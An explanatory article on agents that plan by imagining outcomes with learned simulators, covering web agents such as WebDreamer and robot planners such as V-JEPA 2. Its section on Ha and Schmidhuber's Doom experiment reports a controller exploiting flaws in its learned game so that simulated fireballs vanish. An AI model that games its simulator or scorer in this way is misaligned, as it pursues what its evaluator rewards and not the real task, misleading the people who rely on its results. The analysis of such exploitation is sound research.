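# Language models and video generators as world simulators for agent planning

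## What does it mean for an agent to plan by imagining outcomes?

An agent plans by imagining outcomes when it predicts what each of several possible actions would lead to, rates the predictions, and carries out the action whose prediction rates best. The idea is old in artificial intelligence. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, trace the learned version to an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber, which gave a controller a second module, the "world model", that predicted the next input from past inputs and actions. Since 2023 researchers have often used a large language model or a video generator as the predictor, neither of which was built for the agent's particular environment. Agents that plan by imagining outcomes tend to pick actions whose predicted outcomes are better than the real ones.

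### The planning loop

A web agent is a program that operates a browser on someone's behalf. Suppose the user wants an external hard disk and the agent is on the front page of a shop. The agent's observation is what it can see there, such as a screenshot or the text of the page. A language model proposes three possible next actions, called candidates: click "Office Products", click "Electronics", or type "Disk" into the search box. These three candidates come from an illustration in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the web planner WebDreamer.

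The simulator takes the observation and one candidate and produces an imagined outcome. For "Electronics" this might be a sentence to the effect that the page would now list computers, cameras and storage devices. "Simulator" and "world model" mean the same thing, namely a learned model that predicts what will follow if the agent takes a given action, and its output may be text, video or an internal string of numbers that no person could read. A scorer then rates the imagined outcome by how far it seems to advance the task. The scorer may be another prompted language model, a learned value function, or a measure of distance to a picture of the goal. Its rating is the candidate's predicted score. With *o* for the observation and *a*₁ to *a*ₙ for the N candidates, the whole choice fits on one line:

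$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_1, \dots, a_N\}} \mathrm{score}(\mathrm{sim}(o, a))$$

The agent imagines an outcome for each candidate action, scores the outcomes, and chooses the action whose outcome scores highest. It acts on the real website only once, when it executes that action.

In Gu and colleagues' illustration "Electronics" scores 0.8 and wins. The other figures below are invented, to show how the remaining terms fit together.

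| Candidate | Predicted score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Click "Office Products" | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Click "Electronics" | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Type "Disk" | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A candidate's true value is how good it is when the agent executes it, for example the share of attempts that end with the right disk in the basket when the agent begins with that candidate. The agent never sees this column. Regret is the true value of the best available candidate minus the true value of the one chosen. In the table it is zero because the agent's favourite, "Electronics", is also the best candidate. If the agent had typed "Disk" instead, its regret would have been 0.1.

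Best-of-N means sampling N candidates and executing the one with the highest predicted score. The loop above is best-of-N with a simulator that predicts the outcome of each candidate before scoring.

A planner can also look more than one click ahead. The horizon is the number of steps the simulator imagines before the scorer rates the result. With a horizon of two, the simulator predicts the Electronics page, then predicts what would follow from a plausible next click proposed for that page. Longer horizons take more computation. If ten actions are open at every step, an exhaustive search has ten sequences to score at horizon one and a thousand at horizon three. Longer horizons are also riskier, because every step after the first starts from an imagined page that may not exist.

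For this reason, most planners execute only the first action of an imagined sequence, observe what actually happens, and plan again from there. This replanning is known in control engineering as model predictive control or receding-horizon control. The agent uses the imagined later steps to choose the first one, then discards them.

### Why not just try the actions?

A chess program runs much the same loop, using the rules of chess as its simulator, and those rules predict the result of each move exactly. Alver and Precup (2022) point out in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that methods that plan at the moment of choice were developed under this assumption of an exact model, in domains such as board games. A shop's website comes with no such model. The obvious alternative to a learned simulator is to explore the website itself, which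 works on a test copy that researchers host themselves. The agent follows a path, and if the path fails, software resets the site and replays the clicks up to the point where the agent can try a different one.

An agent cannot reset a live website after acting on it. Gu and colleagues point out that on a single site like Amazon, actions such as submitting an order, creating an account and changing privacy settings alter the site's state and may be impossible to undo. In other settings, the obstacle is time or money. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, notes that in machine-learning engineering a single action, such as training a model, can take days, and that validating a scientific result can take months. A robot can act only as fast as its hardware allows. Yang mostly discusses training agents, but the argument also applies to planning. Imagining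 a purchase takes only a query to a model, and the agent can make many such queries at once.

An agent that plans by imagining outcomes gives up the guarantee that it is comparing real consequences. A simulated online shop may look right but fail to reproduce processes the page doesn't show. Yang gives payment processing as an example of something a simulated interface can only approximate.

### Planning at decision time and training inside a simulator

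*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-length overview, distinguishes two ways an agent can use a simulator, based on when it uses it. In decision-time planning, the agent searches over possible futures from its present situation, acts, and repeats. In background planning, it generates imaginary experience in bulk and uses it to improve a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions. Once the policy is good enough, the agent can act without the simulator. Decision-time planning is the subject here, though most of the older literature concerns background planning.

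Decision-time planning is slower because the agent has to search at every step, but the simulator need not be tied to any goal. An agent can use the same model of how websites respond to clicks to buy a disk or cancel a subscription, and only the scorer has to change.

The two also differ in how long a simulator error affects the agent. Alver and Precup describe decision-time planning as computing a single action for the current state, after which the agent usually discards the value estimates behind it. A simulator error can therefore spoil one choice, and the next real observation gives the agent a chance to notice, though it may not be able to undo an action such as submitting an order. A policy trained on the same error repeats it in every later situation that resembles the first.

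### Ordinary errors and exploited errors

Every learned simulator makes mistakes, but most of them don't harm a planner. All three predicted scores in the table are off by 0.1, and the agent still chose well. If we add a fourth candidate, a link marked "Clearance", the simulator might predict a page of half-price hard disks, which the scorer rates 0.9. Suppose the real page sells towels and its true value is 0.1. The agent would click "Clearance", and its regret would rise from zero to 0.6.

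This is an exploited error because the planner selected the candidate as a result of the simulator overrating it. If the simulator had described the towels correctly but the scorer had rated them too highly because of the word "clearance", the planner would have made the same choice, and that would also count as exploitation. Exploitation requires no intent. The planner picks the candidate with the highest score, and a large enough error in a candidate's favour can give it that score.

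The agent's regret depends heavily on whether the simulator overrates or underrates a candidate. Suppose the simulator had instead given "Electronics", the best candidate, a score of zero. With "Clearance" ruled out, the agent would have typed "Disk", and its regret would have been 0.1. If the planner ranks the other candidates correctly, underrating the best one causes regret equal only to the gap between it and the runner-up, while overrating a single bad one can cause regret as large as the gap between the best candidate and the worst.

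Comparing more candidates also makes an agent more likely to act on an overly favourable prediction. Suppose one prediction in fifty is far too favourable, and an action with such a prediction always ranks above those without one. An agent that executes the first action it thinks of will choose one of these overrated actions in 2 percent of its decisions. With the same simulator, a planner that compares twenty independent candidates will have at least one overrated action among them about a third of the time, and will choose it. Picking the action with the best predicted outcome favours the simulator's overestimates, an effect related to what decision analysts call the optimizer's curse.

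Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a simulator is safe to plan with. With "Clearance" included, the four predicted scores are off by 0.275 on average. A simulator that overrated every candidate by 0.3 would be less accurate, but a planner using it would choose "Electronics" every time, because adding the same error to every score doesn't change their order.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable, relative to a task and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that π is strictly better in reality but the model rates π′ strictly higher. The paper proves that when the set contains all policies, including those that change their rule from one step to the next, any model that does not order them exactly as reality does is exploitable, except in degenerate cases where the model or reality values every policy equally.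 Restricting the set to finitely many policies still gives no general guarantee that an imperfect model can avoid such reversals, although a comparable guarantee exists for faulty reward functions.

How much this matters for a web agent is less clear. The theorem establishes that a reversed pair exists, but the two policies may differ only slightly, or may be ones that a planner choosing among five clicks would never compare. The paper also gives a relaxed definition under which a short enough horizon is safe. Still, the direction of the result fits an observation that Alver and Precup made four years earlier about models that preserve the order of policies. Each policy added to the set is another condition the model has to meet, so fewer models meet them all. A model has to order three pairs correctly to rank three candidates, and 190 pairs to rank twenty.

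### The learned game of 2018

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes the best-known case of an agent exploiting a learned simulator. Its agent learned a policy inside the simulator and did no planning at decision time, but the fault is the same and unusually easy to see.

Ha and Schmidhuber used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters at the far end of a room throw fireballs and the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. They recorded 10,000 runs of random play. One neural network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the player would die, from the current state and the player's action. Together, the two networks could simulate the game without running it. An evolutionary algorithm then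 tuned a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, to survive as long as possible in the simulation. Ha and Schmidhuber tested the controller in the actual game only after this training.

In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the simulated monsters from firing during some runs. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller's movements made it fizzle out. These movements don't have that effect in Doom itself. Ha and Schmidhuber argue that when a policy works in the model but fails in the game, it is usually because the policy visits states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. Their controller could also read the simulator's hidden state, which made these errors easier to find. A planner that receives only a paragraph of predicted text can't read the simulator's hidden state.

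They addressed the problem by adding randomness to each predicted frame. A setting called temperature controls how much, and they trained controllers at five temperatures. Random play in the real game scored 210.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
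| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Ha and Schmidhuber report that at a temperature of 0.10, the first row, the imitation monsters fail to fire whatever the player does. Nearly every way of playing then earns close to full marks, so the controller has no particular flaw to find and learns nothing useful. The row is therefore probably not an example of exploitation, although it looks like the most extreme one. The vanishing fireballs are a clearer example, because one way of moving beat the others by relying on a flaw in the imitation. Adding noise made such tricks unreliable and the controllers better at the real game, but at 1.30 the imitation had become so hard that the real score fell again.

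*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the episode in a collection of AI systems that surprised their makers. The collection also includes cases in which the simulator was hand-written code. For example, agents playing hide-and-seek learned to "surf" on boxes by exploiting a quirk of the physics engine. Agents can therefore exploit flaws in either kind of simulator, but a learned simulator also has flaws that no programmer wrote, in places where the training data was sparse.

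### From one game to general models

Ha and Schmidhuber's simulator covered only one scenario of one game. This was typical of work on learned models, which Yang observes had concentrated on a separate model and policy for each task. In May 2023, *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* introduced Reasoning via Planning, a method that instead prompts an ordinary pretrained language model to act as the simulator. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, the language model takes a description of the blocks and a proposed move and generates a description of the new arrangement. The same model proposes the moves, and a search algorithm explores the imagined sequences without interacting with a real environment. WebDreamer took a similar approach to websites the following year. Other systems, such as Google DeepMind's Genie, generate interactive worlds as video.

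The change removed the most laborious step, collecting thousands of runs in each new environment. It also made it harder to judge support, meaning how well a simulator's training data cover the actions under comparison. In 2018, those data were 10,000 recorded games that anyone could inspect. A model pretrained on a large part of the internet will produce a fluent prediction for almost any button on almost any page, whether or not its training data included anything similar. For robots, Yang reports that it is poorly understood how well such simulators generalise to new scenes and instructions, and unclear whether more data or better architectures would solve the problem.

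## How do language-model agents imagine the results of their actions?

In Reasoning via Planning, the same language model simulates the results of actions, supplies much of the score and, in most tasks, proposes the actions. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* applies the method to school mathematics, formal logic and Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle in which the method's parts are easiest to see.

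The rules of the puzzle determine the legal moves. For each move, the program prompts the model to predict what will change, then adds the new facts to its description of the blocks and deletes those that no longer hold. Each move has two rewards. One is the log probability that the model assigns to the move, and the other increases with the number of goal conditions that the predicted arrangement meets.

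Monte Carlo tree search, a standard algorithm in game-playing programs, then explores the predicted states as a branching tree. From a state *s* it follows the action *a* that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(c(s,a))}}$$

where *Q* is the current estimate of future reward, *N* counts visits to a state, and *c*(*s*, *a*) is the state that the action leads to. The square root is large for branches that the search has rarely visited, and the weight *w* sets how much this matters. At the edge of the tree, the search adds new moves with their predicted states, follows one line of play to its end and uses the rewards along it to update *Q*. After a fixed number of rounds it returns a whole plan, usually the path with the highest reward.

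The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, grouped by the number of moves in the shortest solution. "Direct" means the model wrote out a plan step by step without searching.

| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, direct | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4, direct | 50 | 63 | 40 |
| LLaMA-33B, 10 rounds of search | 100 | 86 | 26 |
| LLaMA-33B, 20 rounds of search | 100 | 88 | 42 |

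With 20 rounds of search, a much weaker model outperformed GPT-4. In the harder of two settings, Llama-2 70B, a larger model than the first, solved 51 percent of a fuller set of puzzles with search and 5 percent without it. Even with search, it solved only 9 percent of the puzzles that needed twelve moves.

The rewards can favor a plan because of an error in the model's predictions. A plan whose predicted arrangement meets the whole goal receives a very large bonus, so the search is sure to return it. Because the program checks the predicted arrangement, a plan that would fail with real blocks can receive the bonus if the model has lost track of a block. The main tests used at most five blocks, which limits how much the model can lose track of.

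In mathematics, an action is a sub-question, and the simulator's answer to it serves as the prediction. The program samples several answers and rewards the step according to the share that agree with the most common one. This lowers the reward for predictions that the model can't reproduce, but a mistake it makes every time receives the full reward. On a set of school word problems, the method solved 48.6 percent with ten rounds of search, compared with 29.4 percent for a single direct attempt. A majority vote over ten direct attempts solved 46.8 percent, so search helped far less here than in Blocksworld.

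### WebDreamer, step by step

Much of a website's state sits on a server where the agent can't see it. Gu and colleagues still expected a language model to predict a site's behaviour fairly well, because designers make websites predictable for people. A "Submit" button submits a form, and a picture of a product leads to the product's page. A model trained on large amounts of web data should have learned many of these patterns.

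WebDreamer gives the model a screenshot with a number on every element the agent can use, and a text list of those elements. The model proposes actions such as clicking, typing, scrolling or going back, and the program keeps the top few. WebDreamer then prompts the model again to discard candidates that aren't worth simulating. Gu and colleagues added this self-refinement step because some pages offer many sensible actions and others only one, so a fixed number of candidates sometimes includes irrelevant ones. Performance fell when they removed the step, and they attribute the drop to noise from simulating irrelevant actions.

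For each remaining candidate, the model writes a short description of what would change. In the hard-disk example, it predicts that clicking "Electronics" will display three sub-categories: "Computers & Accessories", "Accessories & Supplies" and "Car & Vehicle Electronics". It describes only the changes because most of a page stays the same after a click, and writing out the full page would require precise details that the model would often have to make up. At a horizon of two, a separate prompt generates a next action from the predicted description, here a click on "Computers & Accessories", and the model describes that result too.

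The model then rates each imagined sequence as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). WebDreamer samples this rating several times and averages the results. Three ratings of 1 and two of 0.5, for instance, would give the 0.8 that "Electronics" received. Averaging reduces variation in the ratings, but it doesn't correct errors in the simulation, because every rating is based on the same predicted text.

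The scoring prompt includes a warning about such errors. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026), which adapts the prompt to desktop software, reproduces the original wording. According to the warning, the state changes are predictions that may not match the real website, and some of the proposed actions may not be available there. The scorer cannot check any of this and can only judge whether the description seems plausible.

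Finally, the agent executes the first action of the best sequence and replans. It stops when the model issues a "stop" action, when it reaches a step limit, or when it has repeated an action more than three times.

### What simulation added

VisualWebArena is a benchmark of tasks on three websites that researchers host themselves: a classifieds site, a forum modelled on Reddit and a shop. With GPT-4o, a reactive agent, which acts on the current page without looking ahead, completed 17.6 percent of the tasks. WebDreamer completed 23.6 percent, or 23.2 percent in a second table in the same paper. A tree search that tried actions on the actual sites and backtracked when they failed completed 26.2 percent. Using imagined pages therefore achieved about two-thirds of the improvement gained by using real ones. These results are for models of 2024 and 2025, so the absolute success rates are a poor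 guide to how agents perform today.

WebDreamer also outperformed the reactive agent on Mind2Web-Live and Online-Mind2Web, two benchmarks that use live websites. Gu and colleagues report that WebDreamer is four to five times as efficient as tree search.

An agent might improve just because it considers several actions before choosing, even without simulating them. To test this, Gu and colleagues removed the simulator and had the scorer rate each candidate action directly. This agent did slightly better than the reactive one but much worse than the full system. For GPT-4o on these tasks, most of the benefit therefore depended on writing out the predicted outcome before rating it.

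The version that Gu and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025 also compares simulators. Dreamer-7B is a 7-billion-parameter model that the team trained to predict web pages. It is based on Qwen2-VL, a family of openly available models that accept images and text. The table shows the percentage of VisualWebArena tasks completed.

| Simulator | All | Shop | Forum | Classifieds |
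|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reactive agent) | 17.6 | 19.3 | 14.3 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2 | 20.2 | 11.1 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 21.0 | 24.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Dreamer-7B | 21.9 | 25.4 | 15.9 | 21.4 |
| Dreamer-7B, trained further on each site | 23.2 | 26.3 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 26.3 | 17.5 | 23.2 |
| Real pages (tree search) | 26.2 | 28.9 | 20.6 | 26.8 |

Without specialised training, the 7B model made planning no better than not planning, and worse on the forum, despite the extra predictions it required. Planning with the larger Qwen model helped, but a 7B model with specialised training did slightly better.

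### Why looking further ahead helped less

Gu and colleagues also varied the planning horizon, using GPT-4o on a subset of Online-Mind2Web. WebDreamer beat the reactive agent at one, two and three steps, but by less at two and three. They traced most of the problem to the prompt that proposes the next action inside the simulation. The model tended to propose actions that would help complete the task even when the predicted page didn't offer them. At longer horizons, all the candidates therefore looked roughly right, which made it harder for the scorer to distinguish them.

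A hypothetical extension of the hard-disk task shows how this can affect the agent's choice. At a horizon of one, the simulator predicts that clicking "Office Products" leads to paper, pens and printers, and the scorer gives it 0.3. "Electronics" gets 0.8. At a horizon of two, the model must also propose a next click on the predicted office-products page. It proposes "External Hard Drives", a link that page doesn't contain, and the simulator predicts a page of hard drives. "Office Products" now scores 0.8 too, so the agent may choose it. If the true values are 0.2 for "Office Products" and 0.7 for "Electronics", that choice has a regret of 0.5.

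The imaginary link raised the poor candidate's score by 0.5 but didn't change the good candidate's score, because "Electronics" already led somewhere useful. The scoring prompt includes a warning about unavailable actions, which covers this case, but it evidently wasn't enough to prevent the error.

A simulator can make the same kind of mistake in a single step. *Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that typed "restaurants near CMU Posner Hall" into a search box without deleting the text already there. The simulator predicted the desired search results, but on the real page the leftover text would become part of the query. Scoring actions by the prediction alone would give no advantage to clearing the box first.

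That case comes from a sample of 50 wrong predictions that they sorted by hand. In 42 percent, the simulator had invented something, such as products that the shop doesn't sell. Another 26 percent, including the search box, came from misunderstanding how part of a page works. A further 24 percent were correct but too vague to be useful, such as "various order-related functionalities", and the remaining 8 percent were other errors. Invented products and searches that work when they shouldn't can easily favour the candidate. However, the sample contains only wrong predictions, so it doesn't show how often the simulator is wrong overall or how many of these errors changed the agent's choice.

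### Training a simulator on web pages

Chae and colleagues first tested whether existing models could predict web pages. They gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a page and an action, and asked which of two pages would come next. The wrong answer was a page from the same browsing session with similar wording. The models were right 54.75 percent of the time on average, where guessing would give 50. They conclude that such models lack a world model. That seems too strong, given that GPT-4o's predictions improved WebDreamer's choices. The test required models to tell apart two long and nearly identical page listings, which is a different skill from predicting that an "Electronics" link leads to a page of electronics.

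In a second test, models had to pick the right action from ten. GPT-4o picked correctly 53 percent of the time when given only the current page, and 73 percent when also given the real page that each action led to. The 20-point difference is a good argument for simulation. But GPT-4o still chose wrongly 27 percent of the time with perfect one-step predictions, and improving the simulator would not fix those errors.

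To train their own simulator, Chae and colleagues had an agent attempt 870 machine-written tasks on WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites, and collected about 14,000 transitions from one page to the next. A matching algorithm compared the pages before and after each action and listed the elements that appeared, disappeared or changed. A language model turned the list into a short description, and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict that description from the task, the current page and the action. They trained a second copy of Llama-3.1-8B as the scorer, to predict what fraction of a recorded task was complete at each step.

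At each step, the finished agent samples 20 actions, simulates the three most frequent, and executes the one with the highest score. With GPT-4o choosing the candidates, success on WebArena rose from 12.8 to 16.6 percent. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 9.4 to 13.5 percent. The agent took 140 seconds per task. A tree search on the real sites reached 19.2 percent but took 748 seconds per task.

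The most informative comparison used GPT-4o-mini on 200 of the tasks.

| Version of the agent | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Scores actions directly, no simulation | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini as simulator, prompted with two examples | 17.5 |
| Trained simulator that predicts the whole page | 14.5 |
| Trained simulator that describes only the changes | 22.0 |

An untrained simulator added nothing here but helped in WebDreamer's comparison with an agent that had no simulation, most likely because WebDreamer used a stronger model. Its simulator was GPT-4o, while this one was the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and an untrained 7B simulator also added nothing in WebDreamer's own tests. With 200 tasks, the difference between 18.0% and 17.5% is one task, and the best version solved only eight more than the version without simulation. Training a simulator to predict whole pages, which contain more detail, made the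 agent perform worse than it did with no simulator.

Considering more candidate actions also helped, at least up to nine. With one step of search, the success rate rose from 7.1 percent with one candidate to 17.1 percent with three and 20.5 percent with nine. A larger set is more likely to include both good actions and overrated ones, but in this range the benefit evidently outweighed the harm. When Chae and colleagues searched three steps deep, they used the real site to move from one step to the next, because prediction errors accumulated when they relied on the simulator alone.

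A trained simulator seems to help more when the task is close to its training data. On Mind2Web, a benchmark of recorded tasks from 137 websites, Chae and colleagues trained a simulator on the benchmark's training set and added it to an existing agent. Success on new tasks rose from 15.3 to 25.4 percent. On websites outside the training data it rose only from 6.2 to 8.5 percent, and in new subject areas from 9.5 to 10.1 percent. The harder tests may leave less room for any method to help, but the results would also fit a simulator that is reliable mainly near its training data.

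Gu and colleagues addressed the same problem with a large training set. To train Dreamer-7B, they had software explore the web at random and take screenshots before and after each action, collecting 3.1 million interactions from 1.2 million web addresses. Qwen2-VL-72B described the change between each pair of screenshots, and Dreamer-7B learned to produce that description from only the first screenshot and the action. This may explain why it outperformed the 72B model as a simulator, since the 72B model was given the result of each action when it wrote the descriptions. Performance on the live-web benchmarks generally improved with more training data, though the gains were smaller at the largest scales on Mind2Web-Live. Training on a further 25,000 interactions from each VisualWebArena site raised success on the classifieds site from 21.4 to 25.0 percent but made no difference on the forum,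 where pages are long and dense with text.

Both teams also tested their simulators separately from the agent, but both measures are weak at detecting favourable errors. Chae and colleagues counted how many sentences in a description of the real next page also appeared, in substance, in the prediction. Their simulator covered 43 percent of the sentences and GPT-4o covered 34 percent. This measure penalises only omissions, so inventing a product does not lower the score.

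Gu and colleagues checked whether the right action scored at least as high as the wrong ones in 141 situations. Dreamer-7B passed in 83.0 percent of them, and GPT-4o and the untrained 7B model each passed in 80.9 percent. Because ties count as passes, a simulator that made every action look equally promising would score 100 percent, and something close to this went wrong at longer horizons. A stricter version of the test, which requires a pass in every situation in a task, correlated strongly with success on Mind2Web-Live, at 0.85. But on the original test, the untrained 7B model matched GPT-4o, even though it finished six points behind GPT-4o on VisualWebArena.

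### Simulators for web and computer use since 2025

The planning loop has changed little since WebDreamer. *WebEvolver* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same three-level score but trains the simulator alongside the agent. The agent, built on Llama-3.3-70B, attempts tasks on real websites, and the same model judges which attempts succeeded. Those attempts become training data for both the agent and the simulator. The simulator then generates imaginary browsing sessions for further training and predicts several steps ahead when the agent chooses an action.

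Fang and colleagues report a 10 percent improvement over an earlier self-training agent, but this figure covers the whole framework and can't be credited to planning alone. They argue that invented pages do little harm in training, because the agent needs to learn flexible behaviour and doesn't need perfect predictions. That argument doesn't apply when the agent is choosing an action, because an invented page can then affect what it does on a real site. The filter for successful attempts could make this worse, because a simulator trained mostly on successful sessions has few examples of dead ends and may predict too few of them.

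Other systems change what the simulator knows or when the agent consults it. *R-WoM* (2025) retrieves outside information for a simulator of computer use. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) describes this retrieval as a way to counter invented details and outdated training knowledge. Its own system uses the simulator's knowledge of how pages change when proposing candidate actions as well as when choosing among them. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, distinguishes between simulators that produce possible futures, from which the agent chooses, and verifiers that screen or rewrite an action the agent has already proposed.

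*Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) replaces the separate prompts with one model trained to assess its situation, propose actions and predict their consequences in a single stretch of reasoning. The model also learns to decide when such planning is worthwhile. In preparing the training examples, the developers cut plans for highly uncertain web browsing to at most two steps, so the model's web plans were still short two years after WebDreamer.

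When agents act on whole computers rather than websites, even an accurate prediction of the screen can miss what an action did. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) points out that deleting a file can change a computer's state without producing any informative output. If the simulator correctly predicts that the screen won't change, the scorer has no sign that the file is gone and may rate a destructive action as harmless.

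Newer agents may also need the simulator less. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* reports that a simulator helps little when agents already have a tutorial for their task. WebDreamer's gains came from agents that had no tutorial and had to guess what each button would do. A tutorial already describes much of what the right buttons do, so a simulator may have little to add.

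## How are video generators and interactive worlds used for planning?

A sentence can be enough to describe the result of a web agent's click, but a robot needs to know where a cup will end up and whether the gripper will knock it over on the way. In *Video Language Planning*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2023) argue that language models struggle to reason about shapes and physics, while video models can learn how objects move from footage. Planners for robots and games therefore often use simulators that predict images, or compressed numerical descriptions of images, instead of text.

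Developers use the term "world model" for very different systems, according to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, which reports on Google's researchers in this field. For a planner, the most important differences are what the model predicts and where the action enters the model.

### What the model predicts and where the action enters

UniPi, a system from 2023, plans a robot's movements by first generating a video of the task being completed. If the robot has to put a cup on a plate, a video model takes the current camera picture and the instruction, and generates a video of the cup arriving on the plate. A second model then compares neighbouring frames and infers which movements would turn one into the next, and the robot tries to reproduce the video using these movements. The video model never predicts the result of a particular movement.

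UniSim, also from 2023, starts with an action, either a movement command or a written instruction, and generates a video of what follows. Given three candidate actions, a simulator of this kind produces three videos for a scorer to compare.

Written actions that specify an outcome can bias a video simulator towards favourable predictions, which makes its videos less trustworthy for planning. Given "Put the cup on the plate", a video model that follows instructions well will tend to show the cup on the plate whether or not this robot could get it there. An instruction such as "Move the gripper four centimetres to the left" avoids this problem because it doesn't specify what happens to the cup.

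DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2 predict features instead of pictures. Features are the array of numbers that an encoder produces from a camera picture. The simulator predicts how a movement would change them, and the planner scores a candidate by the distance between the predicted features and those of a picture of the goal.

World action models generate a robot action together with a prediction of the scene after it. Cosmos Policy, which adapts one of Nvidia's Cosmos video models, is an example. A robot can execute the first action such a model generates, or sample several and choose the one with the best predicted future. Because one network produces both the action and the prediction, the two may share mistakes. If the model generates a bad grasp, it may also predict that the grasp will work.

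### One planning step in V-JEPA 2

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, built their simulator in two stages. They first trained an encoder with about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and trained the model to predict the features of the missing parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a smaller network to predict how a robot's actions change the features, using less than 62 hours of recordings of people operating a robot arm remotely. The recordings include failures, which give the simulator some basis for predicting that a grasp will miss.

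An action consists of seven numbers. Three give the change in the gripper's position, three the change in its orientation, and one how far it opens or closes. To choose an action, the planner encodes the current camera picture and a picture of the goal. Each becomes a 16-by-16 grid with 1,408 numbers in every cell. It then looks for the sequence of actions that minimises

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat a_{1:T}) = \lVert P(\hat a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1$$

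where *z*ₖ and *z*_g are the features of the current picture and the goal picture, *s*ₖ is the position of the arm, and *P* is the simulator's prediction after the *T* actions in the sequence. The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two arrays. A smaller sum means a better score.

The search uses the cross-entropy method. Assran and colleagues timed it with a horizon of one action. The planner drew 800 candidate actions from a bell curve centred on no movement, predicted the features each would lead to, and kept the candidates whose predictions were closest to the goal. It then fitted a new bell curve to those candidates and drew 800 more. After ten rounds, the robot executed the average of the final curve, took a new picture and planned again. Choosing one action took 8,000 predictions and 16 seconds on one graphics card.

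The cross-entropy method is more vulnerable to the simulator's errors than best-of-N because it draws each new batch of candidates near the best of the last batch, instead of drawing them all independently. If the simulator overrates a whole region of actions, later batches concentrate there. Assran and colleagues limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger ones are unusual in the training data. The limit keeps the search among actions for which the simulator had more training data.

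Within that range, some errors do little harm. In one test the correct movement was 10 centimetres to one side, but the predicted features best matched the goal for a movement of about 5 centimetres. The direction was right, so the robot could cover the remaining distance in later steps. In all three reaching tests the gripper got within 4 centimetres of its target.

Tasks with objects were harder. The table gives the success rate over ten trials in one of the two laboratories. Neither laboratory appears in the robot training data. Octo is a robot policy that produces actions without simulating them. Cosmos is a video generator with 7 billion parameters. Assran and colleagues trained it further on recordings of the same type of robot and used it as the simulator in the same kind of search.

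| Task | Octo, no planning | Planning with Cosmos | Planning with V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| Pick up and place a box | 10 | 0 | 50 |

The video generator, Cosmos, was larger than V-JEPA 2 but did worse on every task except grasping the box. Its predictions may not have been less accurate, because its planner searched with only 80 candidates per round, a tenth as many as V-JEPA 2's. The search was smaller because Cosmos was slow. Even with 80 candidates, it took four minutes to choose an action, which works out at 0.3 seconds per prediction, compared with 0.002 seconds for V-JEPA 2.

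People also supplied part of the plan. For the pick-and-place tasks, the robot received three pictures, which showed the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination, and the object in place. It worked towards the first for four steps, the second for ten and the last for four. With these pictures, a planner that looks one action ahead only has to get closer to matching the next one. Without them, it would have to look far enough ahead to find that moving towards the cup, and away from the plate, helps get the cup onto the plate. Assran and colleagues list planning over such longer horizons as a limitation.

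They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. When the robot's base is out of view, the simulator can't reliably match a command to a direction in the picture, so its predictions get worse.

### Searching through generated video

*Video Language Planning* handles much longer tasks and generates its own intermediate pictures. In the main experiments, a robot arm pushes coloured blocks around a board to move them all to one area, group them by colour or arrange them in a line, which takes around 1,500 steps of low-level control.

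The planner has three parts. PaLM-E, a Google model that accepts images and text, proposes short instructions based on a picture of the board. A text-to-video model uses the picture and one instruction to generate a clip of the robot carrying it out. A second version of PaLM-E, trained on recordings of completed tasks, scores a picture by estimating how many steps remain until the goal, where fewer is better.

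The search builds long videos, called beams, in parallel. The largest setting that Du and colleagues report for the line task uses two beams. For each beam, the planner proposes four instructions and generates four clips per instruction. It scores the last frame of each of the 16 clips and adds the best clip to the beam. The next round of proposals starts from that clip's last frame. Every five rounds, the planner replaces the worst beam with a copy of the best. At the end, it keeps the beam whose last frame scores highest.

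A separate controller then turns the video into movement. It has learned from recordings which command moves the robot from the situation in one image toward the situation in another. It uses each video frame as its goal for a fixed number of steps. After a set number of actions, the system makes a new plan from the current state of the real board.

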